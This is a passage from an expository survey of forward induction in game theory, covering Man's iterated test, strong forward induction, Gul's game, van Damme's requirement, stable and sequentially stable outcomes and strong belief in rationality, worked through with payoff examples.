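| B, R | (0,0,0) | (3,1,1) | (0,1,−1) |

Player 1 gains by going in only if the others answer T with L and U, or B with R and D. Player 3 wants to play U against T and D against B, and W is always bad for her. Player 2 prefers L if player 3 plays U, and R if player 3 plays W. If player 3 plays D, player 2 prefers R after T and L after B.

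For the outcome Out, every strategy except W is relevant. Suppose T and B are equally rare, so player 3 is indifferent between U and D. If she nearly always plays D, and plays U and W equally rarely, player 2 is also indifferent. He can then play R with probability 2/3, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 from B. (Man prints player 2's probabilities the other way round, but B would then give player 1 only 1.) If player 3 instead plays U with probability 2/3 and player 2 plays L, player 1 gets 2 from T. In this second case W can be far rarer than U and D, as the test requires, so Out passes.

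B was relevant only because player 2 might play R, and he was willing to do so only because W was as likely as U, which the test has now ruled out. With W far rarer than U, player 2 could prefer R only if T were likelier than B and player 3 often played D. But player 3 would play U if T were likelier than B, so R is never a best reply and B can never earn 2. If player 3 must then consider B infinitely less likely than T, she plays U, player 2 plays L, and T gives player 1 nearly 3, so Out fails this round of the test after passing the previous one.

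Man's full definition repeats these steps until no more strategies drop out, which happens after finitely many rounds. Strategies that drop out later stay infinitely more likely than those that dropped out earlier, so the players end up with a ranking in several tiers. She does not insist on running every round, because each one requires all the players, including the one who deviates, to share a more detailed understanding of the ranking. The three-player game suggests how demanding this is, since the second round depends on player 2 comparing the probabilities of U and W in an equilibrium where both are close to zero.

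She also explains why the procedure starts with all the equilibria that share an outcome and then removes some. If any set of equilibria that passes its own test were accepted, then in the outside option game the set containing only "player 1 stays out and player 2 plays R" would qualify, since no strategy in which player 1 goes in is relevant for that equilibrium alone. If the set also had to contain every normal form perfect equilibrium with the outcome, many games would have no such set.

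### Deleting dominated strategies one at a time

Deleting irrelevant strategies differs from applying the test, even though the test leaves them with vanishing probability. Man shows this with the three-by-three game in which (T,L) passed the test but explicable equilibrium excluded it.

| Player 1's strategy | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | (3,3) | (2,3) | (1,0) |
| B | (0,1) | (0,2) | (4,4) |
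| M | (0,2) | (0,1) | (0,0) |

Only T is relevant for player 1 when the outcome is (T,L). For player 2, L and C are relevant and give the same payoff against T. If player 1 plays M by mistake once in 100 plays and B once in 10,000, L is slightly better than C for player 2. M and B are both irrelevant strategies, so the definition permits these probabilities at every round of the test.

M is strictly dominated, because T gives player 1 a higher payoff against every reply. Deleting such a strategy never changes a game's Nash equilibria. But while M is in the game, even a vanishing probability of M can break player 2's tie between L and C in favor of L. Once M is deleted, the only mistake left is B, and C does better than L against B. L is then weakly dominated by C, so (T,L) is no longer a forward induction equilibrium.

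If we delete B, M and R together, (T,L) survives. Man proves that a forward induction equilibrium always remains one when we delete all the irrelevant strategies of all players at the same time. She regards this as the only deletion that forward induction justifies. Kohlberg and Mertens's stable sets are more demanding, since a stable set of a game contains a stable set of the smaller game whichever dominated strategy we delete. Therefore (T,L) cannot be a stable set by itself.

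The same issue arises when we add a dominated strategy. Govindan and Wilson discuss an example from Kohlberg and Mertens in which player 1 has only one strategy and player 2 gets 2 whether he goes left or right, so any choice of his is reasonable. If we add a second strategy for player 1 that always pays her less than the first, and that gives player 2 a payoff of 1 for left and 0 for right, she would never use it, but left becomes player 2's only admissible strategy. If the payoffs of 1 and 0 were swapped, right would be his only admissible strategy.

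In their 2025 paper, they therefore propose that an added dominated strategy is harmless only if the other players' preferences among their own strategies, when they allow for the new one, match their preferences against some mixture of the old ones. The new strategy in the example would meet this condition if it gave player 2 the same payoff on both sides. M does not meet it, because player 2 does at least as well with C as with L against any mixture of T and B, but does better with L when a small chance of M is added to T. By this standard, deleting M removes information that player 2 needs, which supports Man's view that deleting M alone is not harmless.

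### Dominated strategies that seem likelier than better ones

To support (T,L), player 2 must think player 1 is more likely to play M by mistake than B. This is odd because B weakly dominates M. Both give player 1 a payoff of 0 against L and C, but against R, B gives her 4 and M gives her 0.

Zheng objects to this, arguing that forward induction compares strategies only in terms of the outcome under examination and places no restriction on a dominated strategy relative to those that dominate it. His strong forward induction adds the condition that combinations without dominated strategies must be infinitely more likely than combinations that contain one. He calls a strategy "truly relevant" if it is a best reply along a sequence that satisfies this condition. An outcome satisfies strong forward induction if such a sequence also makes truly relevant strategies infinitely more likely than all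 others.

These requirements cannot conflict, because a dominated strategy is never a best reply when every opponent trembles, and so is never truly relevant. Each player's strategies fall into up to three tiers, with truly relevant strategies at the top, undominated ones that are not truly relevant in the middle, and dominated ones at the bottom. In the three-by-three game, T is in the top tier, B in the middle and M at the bottom. Player 2 must consider B much more likely than M, so he prefers C to L, and (T,L) fails.

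In the three-player game, W is dominated, so Zheng's condition makes it far less likely than U from the start. R is then never a best reply, B is not truly relevant, and Out fails in the first round instead of the second. In Reny's game, no strategy is dominated, so the condition has no effect and Out fails for the same reason as before.

Strong forward induction does not reintroduce the problem of deletion order. In the game where player 1 has one good strategy and two equally bad ones, X and Y, both bad strategies are dominated and neither dominates the other, so they share the bottom tier, and both outcomes pass. Zheng also repeats his test, applying the dominance condition in each later round to the strategies that survived the previous one.

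Man, who defends treating M and B alike, leaves open whether a ranking of mistakes should depend on the equilibrium under examination or be the same throughout the game. Zheng's dominance condition gives a ranking that is the same throughout. Myerson's proper equilibrium ranks mistakes by how much payoff they lose near the equilibrium, and it also rejects (T,L), since B loses less than M if there is even a slight chance of R. When both kinds of ranking agree, it is hard to see why player 2 should be free to believe the opposite. Zheng's version seems better on this point, although it is less simple than a single distinction between relevant and irrelevant strategies.

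### Does the 2009 theorem carry over?

The 2009 theorem concerns the original test, which is less demanding than Man's repeated version. Man conjectured an analogous theorem for her version, in which an outcome of a two-player game with perfect recall and generic payoffs passes every round of her test if it results from a proper equilibrium in every game with the same reduced normal form. She uses proper rather than sequential equilibrium because her definition excludes weakly dominated strategies and works with the table.

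She could neither prove the conjecture nor find a counterexample, but she showed that it would be false if either restriction were dropped. A change to the outside option game shows why generic payoffs matter. Let the payoffs from B and R be (2,2) instead of (1,3). Player 1 now gets 2 from B against R, the same as from Out, and 0 against L, so Out weakly dominates B. B is irrelevant and T is relevant, as in the original game, and Out fails forward induction.

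Out remains a proper equilibrium outcome of this game no matter which lotteries are added to the tree. If player 2 plays R with a 1 percent chance of L, player 1 gets 1.98 from B and 0.03 from T. A lottery that takes Out with probability 3/4 and T otherwise gives her about 1.51. B is the mistake that loses her the least, so in a proper equilibrium player 2 may consider it by far the likeliest, and R is his best reply to it. A lottery with a smaller chance of T would do better, but for any fixed chance of T, B gives her more than the lottery once the chance of L is small enough.

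In the original outside option game, player 1 loses a full unit by playing B against R, and she loses less by playing a suitable lottery. A suitable lottery would also do better than B here if the tie were broken in Out's favor. For example, if her payoff from B against R were 1.99, a lottery with a chance of T below 0.5 percent would give her more than B.

Man's other example has three players. Player 1 can choose T or give player 2 the move. Player 2 can end the game with (1,2,2) or return the move to player 1, who then chooses between B, which pays (2,0,0), and M. After T or M, player 3 chooses U or D without knowing which of the two player 1 chose. After T, U pays (3,1,1) and D pays (0,0,0). After M, U pays (0,0,0) and D pays (1,1,1).

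For the outcome (1,2,2), M is irrelevant because B gives player 1 more whenever she gets to move again. T is relevant because it gives her as much as the outcome does if player 3 plays U with a probability close to 1/3. When player 2 almost always ends the game, player 3 must therefore believe that player 1 chose T, and play U. Player 1 would then get 3 from T instead of 1, so the outcome fails the test.

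But the outcome has a proper equilibrium in every redrawn game. Suppose player 3 nearly always plays D. Playing T then loses player 1 almost all of her payoff of 1, while planning M instead of B barely lowers her payoff, because player 2 hardly ever gives her the move back. M is thus a much smaller mistake than T or any fixed lottery between T and B, so player 3 can believe that she is facing M and continue to play D. The example survives small changes to the payoffs, so generic payoffs alone are not enough.

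In both games, a player loses almost nothing by using an irrelevant strategy near some proper equilibrium, but loses a definite amount by using the relevant strategy. The player also loses a definite amount by using any lottery that includes the relevant strategy with a fixed probability, so such a lottery cannot make the irrelevant strategy the worse mistake. Man could not see how the two restrictions together would prevent this in general.

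Govindan and Wilson proved a result close to the conjecture in 2025. In games with generic payoffs and any number of players, a solution concept selects only stable outcomes if it satisfies a version of backward induction and is unaffected by irrelevant added strategies and players. Man had shown that stable outcomes pass every round of her test, so the outcomes selected by such a solution concept satisfy forward induction in her sense. However, Govindan and Wilson assume much more than the conjecture does. Their invariance axioms cover added players and added dominated strategies that don't duplicate existing ones, while Man allows only redundant strategies to be added.

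The conjecture therefore appears to be open. The mathematics database MaRDI lists 35 works citing Govindan and Wilson's 2009 paper, and none has a title that indicates a proof or a counterexample, although a paper on another topic could contain one. A counterexample would be a two-player game with generic payoffs in which some outcome has a proper equilibrium whichever lotteries we add, but fails some round of Man's test. The 2009 theorem would still be true, but backward induction and invariance would not be enough to justify her stronger version.

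## Conflicts with backward induction, and the link to stable equilibria

The 2009 theorem derives forward induction from backward induction and invariance, but an outcome can pass the forward induction test without being subgame-perfect, because the test starts from weakly sequential rather than sequential equilibrium. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) gave such an example in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, attributing it to Faruk Gul, and Man uses it to argue that forward induction does not need backward induction.

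### Gul's game

Player 1 can stay out, which gives payoffs (2,0,0), or go in and then choose M or B. Players 2 and 3 then each pick L or R without seeing her choice or each other's.

| Player 1's choice after going in | Both pick L | One picks L, the other R | Both pick R |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | (0,3,3) | (5,1,1) | (1,0,0) |
| B | (1,0,0) | (5,1,1) | (0,3,3) |

Players 2 and 3 want to match on L if she chose M and on R if she chose B. She does best when they fail to match.

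The subgame after player 1 goes in has only one equilibrium. If players 2 and 3 were sure of M, both would pick L, and she would then get more from B. If they were sure of B, both would pick R, and she would get more from M. She must therefore randomize, so M and B must give her the same payoff. This happens only when players 2 and 3 play L with probabilities x and 1 − x, and her payoff is then 5 − 9x(1 − x), which is never less than 11/4. Players 2 and 3 are both willing to use such probabilities only if all three players randomize evenly, which gives her 11/4. Since staying out gives her 2, she does better by going in, and Out is not subgame-perfect.

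Out is still a Nash equilibrium outcome. If players 2 and 3 both plan to pick L, or both plan to pick R, player 1 would get at most 1 by going in.

Suppose that players 2 and 3 each pick L with probability p = (4 − √7)/9, about 0.15. M gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1 + 8p − 9p², which is exactly 2, and B gives her about 1.3. Players 2 and 3 are willing to randomize with these probabilities if they think she would choose M with probability (2 − p)/3, about 0.62. M is therefore relevant for the outcome Out. In the mirror case they each pick L with probability about 0.85, and B is relevant. Because the test excludes neither move, players 2 and 3 may be certain that she would choose M. Both then pick L, player 1 stays out, and the outcome passes the test.

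A sequential equilibrium could not include that belief, because if player 1 had gone in and expected L from both opponents, she would choose B. Man replies that such a player would not have gone in at all. If players 2 and 3 get to move, either player 1 does not maximize her payoff, and they need not expect her to start, or she did not know that they planned to pick L. M is a sensible choice for someone who expected them mostly to pick R, so they can reasonably predict M.

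This is a good answer to the charge that M is an absurd prediction, but it is less convincing about why players 2 and 3 should agree on M. B explains the surprise equally well if player 1 expected them mostly to pick L, and nothing in the game favors M over B. If player 2 settled on M and player 3 on B, they would fail to match and player 1 would get 5. The outcome Out survives only because the definition of consistent beliefs requires them to hold the same theory about a surprise.

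The two explanations also come from two unconnected sets of equilibria. In one set, the probabilities that players 2 and 3 give L add up to less than 1, so M is better than B. In the other, they add up to more than 1, so B is better. No equilibrium with the outcome Out lies between them, because going in yields at least 11/4 when M and B are equally good. If we applied the test to each set separately, Out would fail. In the first set only M would be relevant, so players 2 and 3 would have to be certain of it and would both pick L, which takes them out of that set. Out would fail in the second set in the same way. Govindan and Wilson's definition treats the two sets together because it depends only on the outcome.

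The example needs two opponents. Suppose that player 1 faced a single opponent in a subgame with two moves each, and that M and B were both relevant for Out. One of the opponent's replies would give her 2 from M and no more from B, and another would give her 2 from B and no more from M. Her payoffs are linear in his probabilities, so some mixture of the two replies would make M and B equally good and give her at most 2 from either. That mixture would be part of an equilibrium of the subgame, so staying out would be subgame-perfect. In Gul's game this argument fails because players 2 and 3 randomize independently, so they sometimes mismatch as their play shifts from "both L" to "both R".

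### Should forward induction only choose among solutions of the subgame?

Van Damme's 1989 requirement would prevent this kind of conflict. Hauk and Hurkens (1999), in *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability*, state it for two-player games in which player 1 can take an outside option or enter a subgame with several equilibria, exactly one of which gives her a higher payoff than the option. If that equilibrium meets whatever standard of rationality one applies, the only plausible outcome is that she enters and both players follow it. Player 2 reasons that a rational player 1 expects an equilibrium of the subgame and would enter only if it gave her more than the outside option. Forward induction then selects among solutions that already satisfy backward induction.

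This is stricter than the Govindan–Wilson test, as van Damme's own example shows. Staying out gives both players 2, and going in leads to the following game.

| Player 1's choice | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | (3,3) | (0,2) | (3,0) |
| B | (0,0) | (3,2) | (0,3) |

The subgame has three equilibria. In the first, the players choose T and L. In the other two, player 2 randomizes evenly, either between L and C or between C and R, and player 1 gets 1.5. Only the first equilibrium gives player 1 more than 2, so Out fails van Damme's requirement.

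The Govindan–Wilson test accepts the outcome Out. If player 2 plays L with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, T gives player 1 exactly 2 and B gives her 1. If the probabilities are reversed, B gives her 2 and T gives her 1. Player 2 is willing to use either mixture when he believes that T has probability 2/3. Both ways of going in are therefore relevant, and the test lets him keep that belief. Out is also subgame-perfect here, so backward induction does not reject it either. Van Damme and Govindan and Wilson disagree about what player 1 could have expected when she went in. Van Damme allows her to expect only one of the three equilibria of the subgame, while Govindan and Wilson allow her to expect any reply compatible with the outcome Out.

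Man replies, as she did about the outside option game, that the way players reach a subgame is itself information, so a solution of the whole game need not contain a solution of the subgame. Kohlberg and Mertens made a similar point in 1986, describing the play leading to a subgame as "a very specific form of preplay communication" (quoted in Hauk and Hurkens). Van Damme uses that communication to pick an equilibrium of the subgame, while Man also lets it support behavior that would not be an equilibrium there.

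Van Damme's reasoning also has a gap when player 1's preferred equilibrium is mixed. Hauk and Hurkens construct a game with an outside option worth 37.5 and a subgame in which each player has three moves. In player 1's preferred equilibrium both players randomize evenly, and she gets about 37.7. If player 2 sees her enter and correctly concludes that she is randomizing evenly, all three of his moves are equally good for him, so he has no reason to randomize evenly himself. If he picks his first move she gets 25 on average, and if he picks his second she gets about 22.7, so she would have done better to stay out even though he understood her intention. Hauk and Hurkens therefore limit the requirement to games in which every best reply to player 1's preferred equilibrium strategy gives her more than the outside option. Van Damme's own example is one of these, because L is player 2's only best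 reply to T.

### Sets of equilibria that survive every small mistake

Kohlberg and Mertens listed backward induction, iterated dominance and invariance as conditions that a self-enforcing solution should satisfy, and looked for a single definition that would satisfy them all. They proposed the stable set. Suppose that whenever a player chooses a pure strategy, there is a small probability δ that the player instead plays a strategy drawn from a fixed distribution. A set of equilibria is stable if, for every choice of these distributions and every small enough δ, the perturbed game has an equilibrium close to the set, and if no smaller closed set has the same property.

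A stable set has to survive every sequence of small trembles, whereas a perfect equilibrium has to survive only one, which can be chosen to suit it. This stronger requirement gives stable sets forward induction properties. In the outside option game, suppose that player 1 plays T by mistake with probability 0.004 and B with probability 0.001. These mistakes give player 2 an expected payoff of 0.004 from L and 0.003 from R, so he plans L. Player 1 then gets nearly 3 from T and abandons Out. Player 2 would be willing to play R only if player 1 also played B deliberately, which she never wants to do. No equilibrium of the disturbed game is near Out, so Out belongs to no stable set. The equilibrium (T, L) survives because each player strictly prefers their own strategy given the other's.

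In Gul's game, however, the set consisting of "Out, both would pick L" and "Out, both would pick R" is stable. If at least a third of player 1's mistakes lead to M, L is a best reply for players 2 and 3 when each expects L from the other. If at most two-thirds lead to M, R is a best reply when each expects R. Every tremble meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one member of the set always survives, though neither survives every tremble. The set contains no sequential equilibrium, so stability as Kohlberg and Mertens first defined it does not guarantee backward induction.

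They also proved a deletion property, which is the closest their paper comes to defining forward induction. If a strategy is an inferior reply in every equilibrium of a stable set, then that set contains a stable set of the game without the strategy. In the outside option game we can therefore delete B, and Out is then no longer stable. The property holds whichever inferior strategy we delete first, whereas a forward induction equilibrium in Man's sense is sure to survive only if we delete all the irrelevant strategies at once.

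### Why some outcome always passes the test

We can use stable sets to prove that the test never rejects every outcome of a game with generic payoffs. Kohlberg and Mertens showed that every game has a stable set contained in a single connected set of equilibria. With generic payoffs, all the equilibria in a connected set have the same outcome, so every such game has at least one stable outcome.

Man proved that a stable outcome passes every round of her version of the test. Her argument uses the freedom to choose the trembles.

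1. Find the relevant strategies for the stable outcome, and choose trembles that make every irrelevant strategy far rarer than every relevant one.
2. Because the set is stable, the disturbed game has an equilibrium close to it.
3. In that equilibrium no player deliberately uses an irrelevant strategy, since it would then be a best reply near an equilibrium with this outcome and so would be relevant.
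4. Irrelevant strategies therefore occur only by mistake, while relevant ones occur at least as often as their own, much larger, trembles. As the trembles shrink, the irrelevant strategies become infinitely less likely than the relevant ones, which is what the test requires.

The trembles need more tiers for later rounds. The same argument applies to Govindan and Wilson's original test. We only have to make each irrelevant strategy less likely than all the other players making relevant deviations at once. Then, when play reaches an information set that relevant strategies can reach, relevant strategies almost certainly led there.

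An outcome can pass the test without being stable, as Man's three-by-three game in the previous section showed. Proving existence through stable outcomes does not guarantee backward induction either, since Out is stable in Gul's game but fails backward induction. Man therefore uses a stronger notion, the fully stable set, which always contains an equilibrium that is sequential in the tree. Every game with generic payoffs has a fully stable outcome, so at least one outcome both passes her test and satisfies backward induction. In Gul's game, that is the outcome in which player 1 goes in and gets 11/4.

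Govindan and Wilson describe the family of definitions in their 2006 paper. The table lists the disturbances that each kind of set must be robust to and the properties it guarantees.

| Kind of set | Disturbances it must survive | Excludes dominated strategies? | Always contains a sequential equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperstable | all small changes in payoffs | no | yes |
| Fully stable | all small restrictions that keep players from using pure strategies exactly | no | yes |
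| Stable | all small trembles | yes | no |
| Mertens-stable | all small trembles, in a stronger sense | yes | yes |

The last row is due to Mertens (1989, 1991), and Gul's game shows the problem he had to fix. As the share of mistakes that lead to M rises from 0 to 1, the surviving equilibrium has to jump from "both pick R" to "both pick L". Backward induction requires a point where that share is consistent with player 1's own best choice. She would choose M against R and B against L, so if the replies changed continuously, they would pass through a point where she is indifferent. That point could be an equilibrium of the subgame, but a jump can skip it. Mertens required the surviving equilibria to form a connected set over the space of trembles, one that cannot be deformed onto its edge. The precise statement uses algebraic topology, which is one reason few applied economists work with it.

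None of these definitions always satisfies van Damme's requirement. In his game, the equilibria with the outcome Out contain stable sets and, as Hillas and Kohlberg pointed out, Mertens-stable sets. Hyperstability, the strictest definition, does exclude the Out equilibria in that game, but Hauk and Hurkens found another game in which the outside option is hyperstable even though van Damme's requirement rejects it. The only concept they found that always agrees with his requirement is an evolutionary one due to Swinkels, based on which behavior small groups of newcomers could invade.

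### From a definition to axioms

Stable sets have useful properties, but the requirement that they survive every tremble is hard to motivate, because it is unclear why players should care about mistakes that nobody expects. Govindan and Wilson have since spent much of their time trying to derive stability from principles that apply to a single person's decisions.

Govindan and Wilson's 2006 paper uses invariance and a strong form of backward induction. The ordinary form requires a solution to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium. The strong form requires that, for every way of perturbing the players' strategies, the solution contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium that this perturbation singles out. They proved that any solution satisfying invariance and the strong form is stable, except that it need not be minimal. The result holds for any number of players, but a skeptic about trembles has little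 reason to accept the strong form, which already refers to every tremble.

Govindan and Wilson (2012), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection for Generic Two‐Player Games*, removed that weakness for two players. They impose three axioms on rules that select closed, connected sets of equilibria, and they named these axioms in a seminar abstract for the Toulouse School of Economics (2010).

- Undominated Strategies: every equilibrium in a solution uses only undominated strategies.
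- Backward Induction: every solution contains at least one quasi-perfect equilibrium.
- Small Worlds: if a larger game adds strategies and players but preserves the original players' options and payoffs whatever the newcomers do, the solutions of the larger game induce the solutions of the original.

With generic payoffs, every solution that satisfies the axioms is stable in Mertens's sense. Although no axiom directly requires solutions to survive all trembles, they do so because the rule must satisfy ordinary backward induction in every larger game that contains the original one.

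The 2025 result for any number of players has axioms covering irrelevant added strategies and players, but it does not use the axiom about undominated strategies. Its conclusion is slightly weaker because each solution must contain a stable set but may be larger, although its outcome must still be stable. According to Govindan and Wilson, dropping the axiom about undominated strategies from the two-player result would weaken it in the same way, and restoring the axiom with more players does not seem to strengthen the conclusion.

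Govindan and Wilson's treatment of beer–quiche illustrates what irrelevant players contribute. If the strong and weak senders are two separate players, adding a lottery over one sender's complete plans no longer works, because no single player chooses for both types. So they add two outsiders with a game of their own. The first outsider can take a sure payoff or make one of two risky moves, and in equilibrium she always takes the sure payoff. For her to do so, the second outsider has to randomize, which he does only if he thinks one risky move is twice as likely as the other.

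The likelier of the outsiders' risky moves also forces the strong sender to drink beer, and the less likely one forces the weak sender to. The weak sender could still drink beer by mistake more often than the strong one, so Govindan and Wilson give her one more strategy. This strategy is dominated, but it lowers her payoff less than choosing beer does, and it also sets the first outsider's move to the less likely of the two. If she deviates from quiche, she now does so through this strategy, so her deviations count toward a move that the second outsider must consider half as likely as the other. A receiver who sees beer must therefore conclude that the sender is probably strong, and the quiche outcome cannot be sustained.

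The argument reaches the usual conclusion without relying on what a beer drinker hoped to gain. It assumes instead that adding outsiders who could override a player's choice of breakfast, but never do, should not change how the others reason. Whether this is easier to accept than forward induction itself probably depends on how attractive one finds invariance. The axioms do settle the case on which Man and the supporters of backward induction disagreed. No quasi-perfect equilibrium of Gul's game results in Out, so no solution that satisfies the axioms can select it. They do not help van Damme, because a rule that selects the Mertens-stable sets satisfies all of them and still allows Out in his game.

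The Govindan–Wilson test can be used to screen candidates for stability. Govindan and Wilson call checking stability directly "a forbidding task", because one has to map the equilibria of all nearby perturbed games and then examine the shape of the result. They suggest using invariance, iterated dominance and forward induction to reduce the candidates, then looking only at connected sets of undominated equilibria, and finally trying a few trembles suited to the application. Every stable outcome passes the forward induction test, so an outcome that fails is not stable. A game with generic payoffs always has a stable outcome, so if only one candidate remains, it must be stable. In the outside option game, one application of the test is enough because it leaves only T with L. In Gul's game, two outcomes pass, and backward induction is needed to eliminate one of them.

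### Sequentially stable outcomes

Dilmé looked for a concept that economists could use more easily than stable sets but that kept most of their selecting power. He starts from a new description of sequential equilibrium. A tremble assigns each action at each information set a minimum probability. In a sequential ε-equilibrium of the disturbed game, a player gives an action more than its minimum probability only if its payoff at that information set is within ε of the best available. An outcome comes from a sequential equilibrium exactly when, for some sequence of trembles and values of ε that both shrink to zero, there are sequential ε-equilibria whose outcomes converge to it.

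A sequentially stable outcome has to satisfy the same condition for every sequence of shrinking trembles. In beer–quiche, the outcome in which both types eat quiche relied on the weak type trembling much more often than the strong one. If both types tremble equally often, nine in ten beer drinkers are strong, and the receiver does not fight them. The strong type then gains one unit by choosing beer. The weak type could make the receiver suspicious only by choosing beer on purpose, which would lower her payoff by at least one unit, far more than the permitted loss of ε. The quiche outcome is therefore not sequentially stable.

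The small margin ε matters for existence. A game with ties may have no stable outcome, because stable sets require exact optimality and may contain equilibria with different outcomes. Dilmé proves that every finite game, with or without ties, has a sequentially stable outcome. He changes the payoffs slightly to remove the ties, takes a stable outcome of a version of the game in which a separate agent makes each of a player's moves, and shows that the limit of these outcomes as the changes vanish is sequentially stable. This is useful in practice because many economic models contain ties by design, for instance when messages do not directly affect payoffs.

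His forward induction property works on single actions. If an action is not a best response in any sequential equilibrium with a sequentially stable outcome, we can remove it and the outcome stays sequentially stable in the smaller game. We can then repeat the step. We can also replace a subgame that has only one sequential equilibrium outcome with the payoffs of that outcome. In Gul's game, this immediately rules out Out, because player 1 gets 2 from Out and 11/4 from going in. In signaling games with generic payoffs, the sequentially stable outcomes are exactly the outcomes of stable sets.

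Dilmé notes that merging a player's consecutive moves can change the result of applying the definition, although reordering simultaneous moves cannot. The result changes in opposite directions in this section's two main examples.

| Game | Does Out pass the forward induction test? | Is Out sequentially stable if player 1 chooses In, then how to play? | Is Out sequentially stable if she chooses everything in one move? |
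|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option game | no | yes | no |
| Gul's game | yes | no | yes |

In the outside option game with two moves for player 1, suppose she plans Out followed by B and player 2 plans R. If she trembles into In, she then chooses B deliberately, so player 2 is nearly sure of B and R is his best reply. Out therefore survives every tremble. If she instead makes a single choice among Out, T and B, no deliberate choice follows a tremble. Trembles that favor T four to one then make player 2 choose L, and Out fails. In Gul's game with a single move, one of the two plans that support Out survives any given tremble, as it did for the stable set, so Out passes. With two moves, player 1's second choice has to be a good one, and Out fails because the subgame is worth more than 2 to her.

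Dilmé's sequential stability therefore allows for every pattern of mistakes within a move, but under it a mistake at one move is no evidence about the next. This reading of mistakes fits backward induction, and it explains why sequential stability misses the oldest example of forward induction when the tree has its usual form. In a game with only simultaneous moves, sequential stability rules out no Nash outcome. Mertens-stable sets exclude Out from both games whichever tree represents them, but finding these sets in all but small games usually requires topological arguments.

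## What players must know: the agreed outcome, learning and public randomization

The Govindan–Wilson test and the theory of stable sets both evaluate an outcome that players already expect. The test also assumes that a player who deviates from this outcome knew everyone expected it and was unsure only about what would happen after a deviation. This assumption determines what the deviator thought she was giving up and limits what she could have hoped to gain.

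In the outside option game, Out gives player 1 a payoff of 2 whatever player 2 does, so she needs no shared expectation to know what she gives up by going in. In beer–quiche, the weak type gets 3 from quiche only if the receiver does not fight quiche eaters. If she expected him to fight them and spare beer drinkers, she would get 1 from quiche and 2 from beer, so she could sensibly choose beer. Only the premise that she knows the outcome rules out this reason for choosing beer. Cho and Kreps acknowledged in 1987 that their Intuitive Criterion "relies heavily on the common knowledge of the fixed candidate equilibrium outcome" (quoted in Battigalli and Siniscalchi 2002, *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*).

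A surprised player's best reason to keep believing the premise is that the surprise does not contradict it. When player 2 sees In, he learns that player 1 was not sure he would answer with R. She may still have known that people normally stay out, and if he revises his beliefs as little as possible, he will go on believing that she knew it.

The weakness of this defense is that a deviator who knows the outcome can at best break even. In the outside option game, a player who went in to gain something must have given L a probability above 2/3, and so did not expect the outcome Out. Player 2 might reasonably prefer this explanation because it gives the deviator a better motive. Both explanations lead to T in this game, but they lead to different replies in Reny's game, which is why explicable equilibrium and the Govindan–Wilson test give different results there.

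### Strong belief in rationality

Some versions of forward induction do not assume that players expect a particular outcome. Hammond (1991) argues in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour* that these versions require less common knowledge than equilibrium does and may capture the intuition behind forward induction better. The main one is extensive-form rationalizability, which Pearce proposed in 1984.

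Extensive-form rationalizability eliminates strategies in rounds. A strategy survives a round if it is optimal, at every information set it does not rule out, under some system of beliefs about the opponents. If opponents' strategies that survived the previous round can reach an information set, the beliefs there must give those strategies probability 1. Battigalli (1997) showed in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games* that the procedure amounts to a rule for revising beliefs in which all players share a ranked series of hypotheses about one another.

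Battigalli and Siniscalchi express the rule with a concept they call strong belief. A player strongly believes something if he is certain of it at the start and at every later information set consistent with it, so he gives it up only when the evidence refutes it. Ordinary certainty at the start of the game does not restrict what he will think after a surprise.

Suppose player 2 strongly believes that player 1 is rational, meaning that player 1's strategy is optimal given her beliefs. In the outside option game, the argument takes three rounds.

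| Round | Player 1's surviving strategies | Player 2's surviving strategies | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out, T | L, R | B earns at most 1, less than Out |
| 2 | Out, T | L | only T explains In, and L is the best reply to T |
| 3 | T | L | player 1 now expects L, so T earns her 3 |

Out is still a sensible choice for player 1 after the first and second rounds, because she may not have worked out what player 2 will infer. It stops being sensible only when she is certain that player 2 is rational and that he strongly believes she is rational.

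The definition also makes precise the choice player 2 faces when he sees In. He could hold two hypotheses, that player 1 is rational and that she expects R. He cannot strongly believe each of them, because he would then have to be certain of both after In, and together they imply Out. He can strongly believe the combination as a single hypothesis. Player 1's choice of In then refutes it, and he may believe that she chose B. A skeptic about forward induction can therefore accept strong belief and dispute only which hypothesis player 2 should keep.

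Under extensive-form rationalizability, a player who sees a move that refutes the most demanding hypothesis about an opponent falls back on the next most demanding one. Battigalli and Siniscalchi illustrate this with a game of Reny's in which two players alternate, and each can stop the game or continue. Stopping at the four successive moves pays (3,0), (1,2), (2,1) and (0,3), and if nobody stops, the payoffs are (4,0). Suppose player 1 continues at the first move. If she is rational, she did not give up 3 to stop at her next move for 2, so she must be hoping for 4, which she would get only if player 2 made a mistake at the last move. Player 2 stops believing that she thinks him rational, but still believes that she is rational. He therefore expects her to continue again, and continues in order to take 3 at the last move, whereas under backward induction he would stop at once for 2.

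Player 1 stops immediately under either theory, so the outcome is the same. The Govindan–Wilson test does not restrict player 2's belief here. In every weakly sequential equilibrium with the outcome (3,0), player 1 earns less than 3 by continuing, so no relevant strategy reaches player 2's move. The test uses only one hypothesis about a deviator, that she knows the outcome and maximizes her payoff, and has no alternative when that hypothesis fails.

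In other games, the test rules out more because it starts from an outcome.

| Game | Govindan–Wilson test | Extensive-form rationalizability |
|---|---|---|
| Outside option pays 2 | only T with L passes | only T with L survives |
| Outside option pays 0.9 | three equilibrium outcomes pass | every strategy survives, so mismatches are possible |
| Reny's game with Out, T and B | Out fails | every strategy survives |
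| Beer–quiche | both eating quiche fails | every strategy survives |

In Reny's game with Out, T and B, player 2 may attribute an unexpected move to T and respond with R. Explicable equilibrium also allows this. In beer–quiche, each type can justify either breakfast with some belief, so a beer drinker may be weak.

The approaches thus agree when a sure payoff rules out the alternatives to the favored explanation, but differ when ruling out an alternative requires knowing what the deviator expected. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that strong belief can also express arguments that depend on the deviator's expectations. They add the assumptions that the sender's and receiver's initial beliefs match a given outcome, and that the receiver strongly believes the sender is rational, holds such beliefs and expects the receiver to be rational. An equilibrium outcome satisfies the Intuitive Criterion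 exactly when these assumptions are consistent with it. They see strong belief as a way to make the assumptions behind each version of forward induction explicit, and do not call any one version the right one.

### Conventions and agreements

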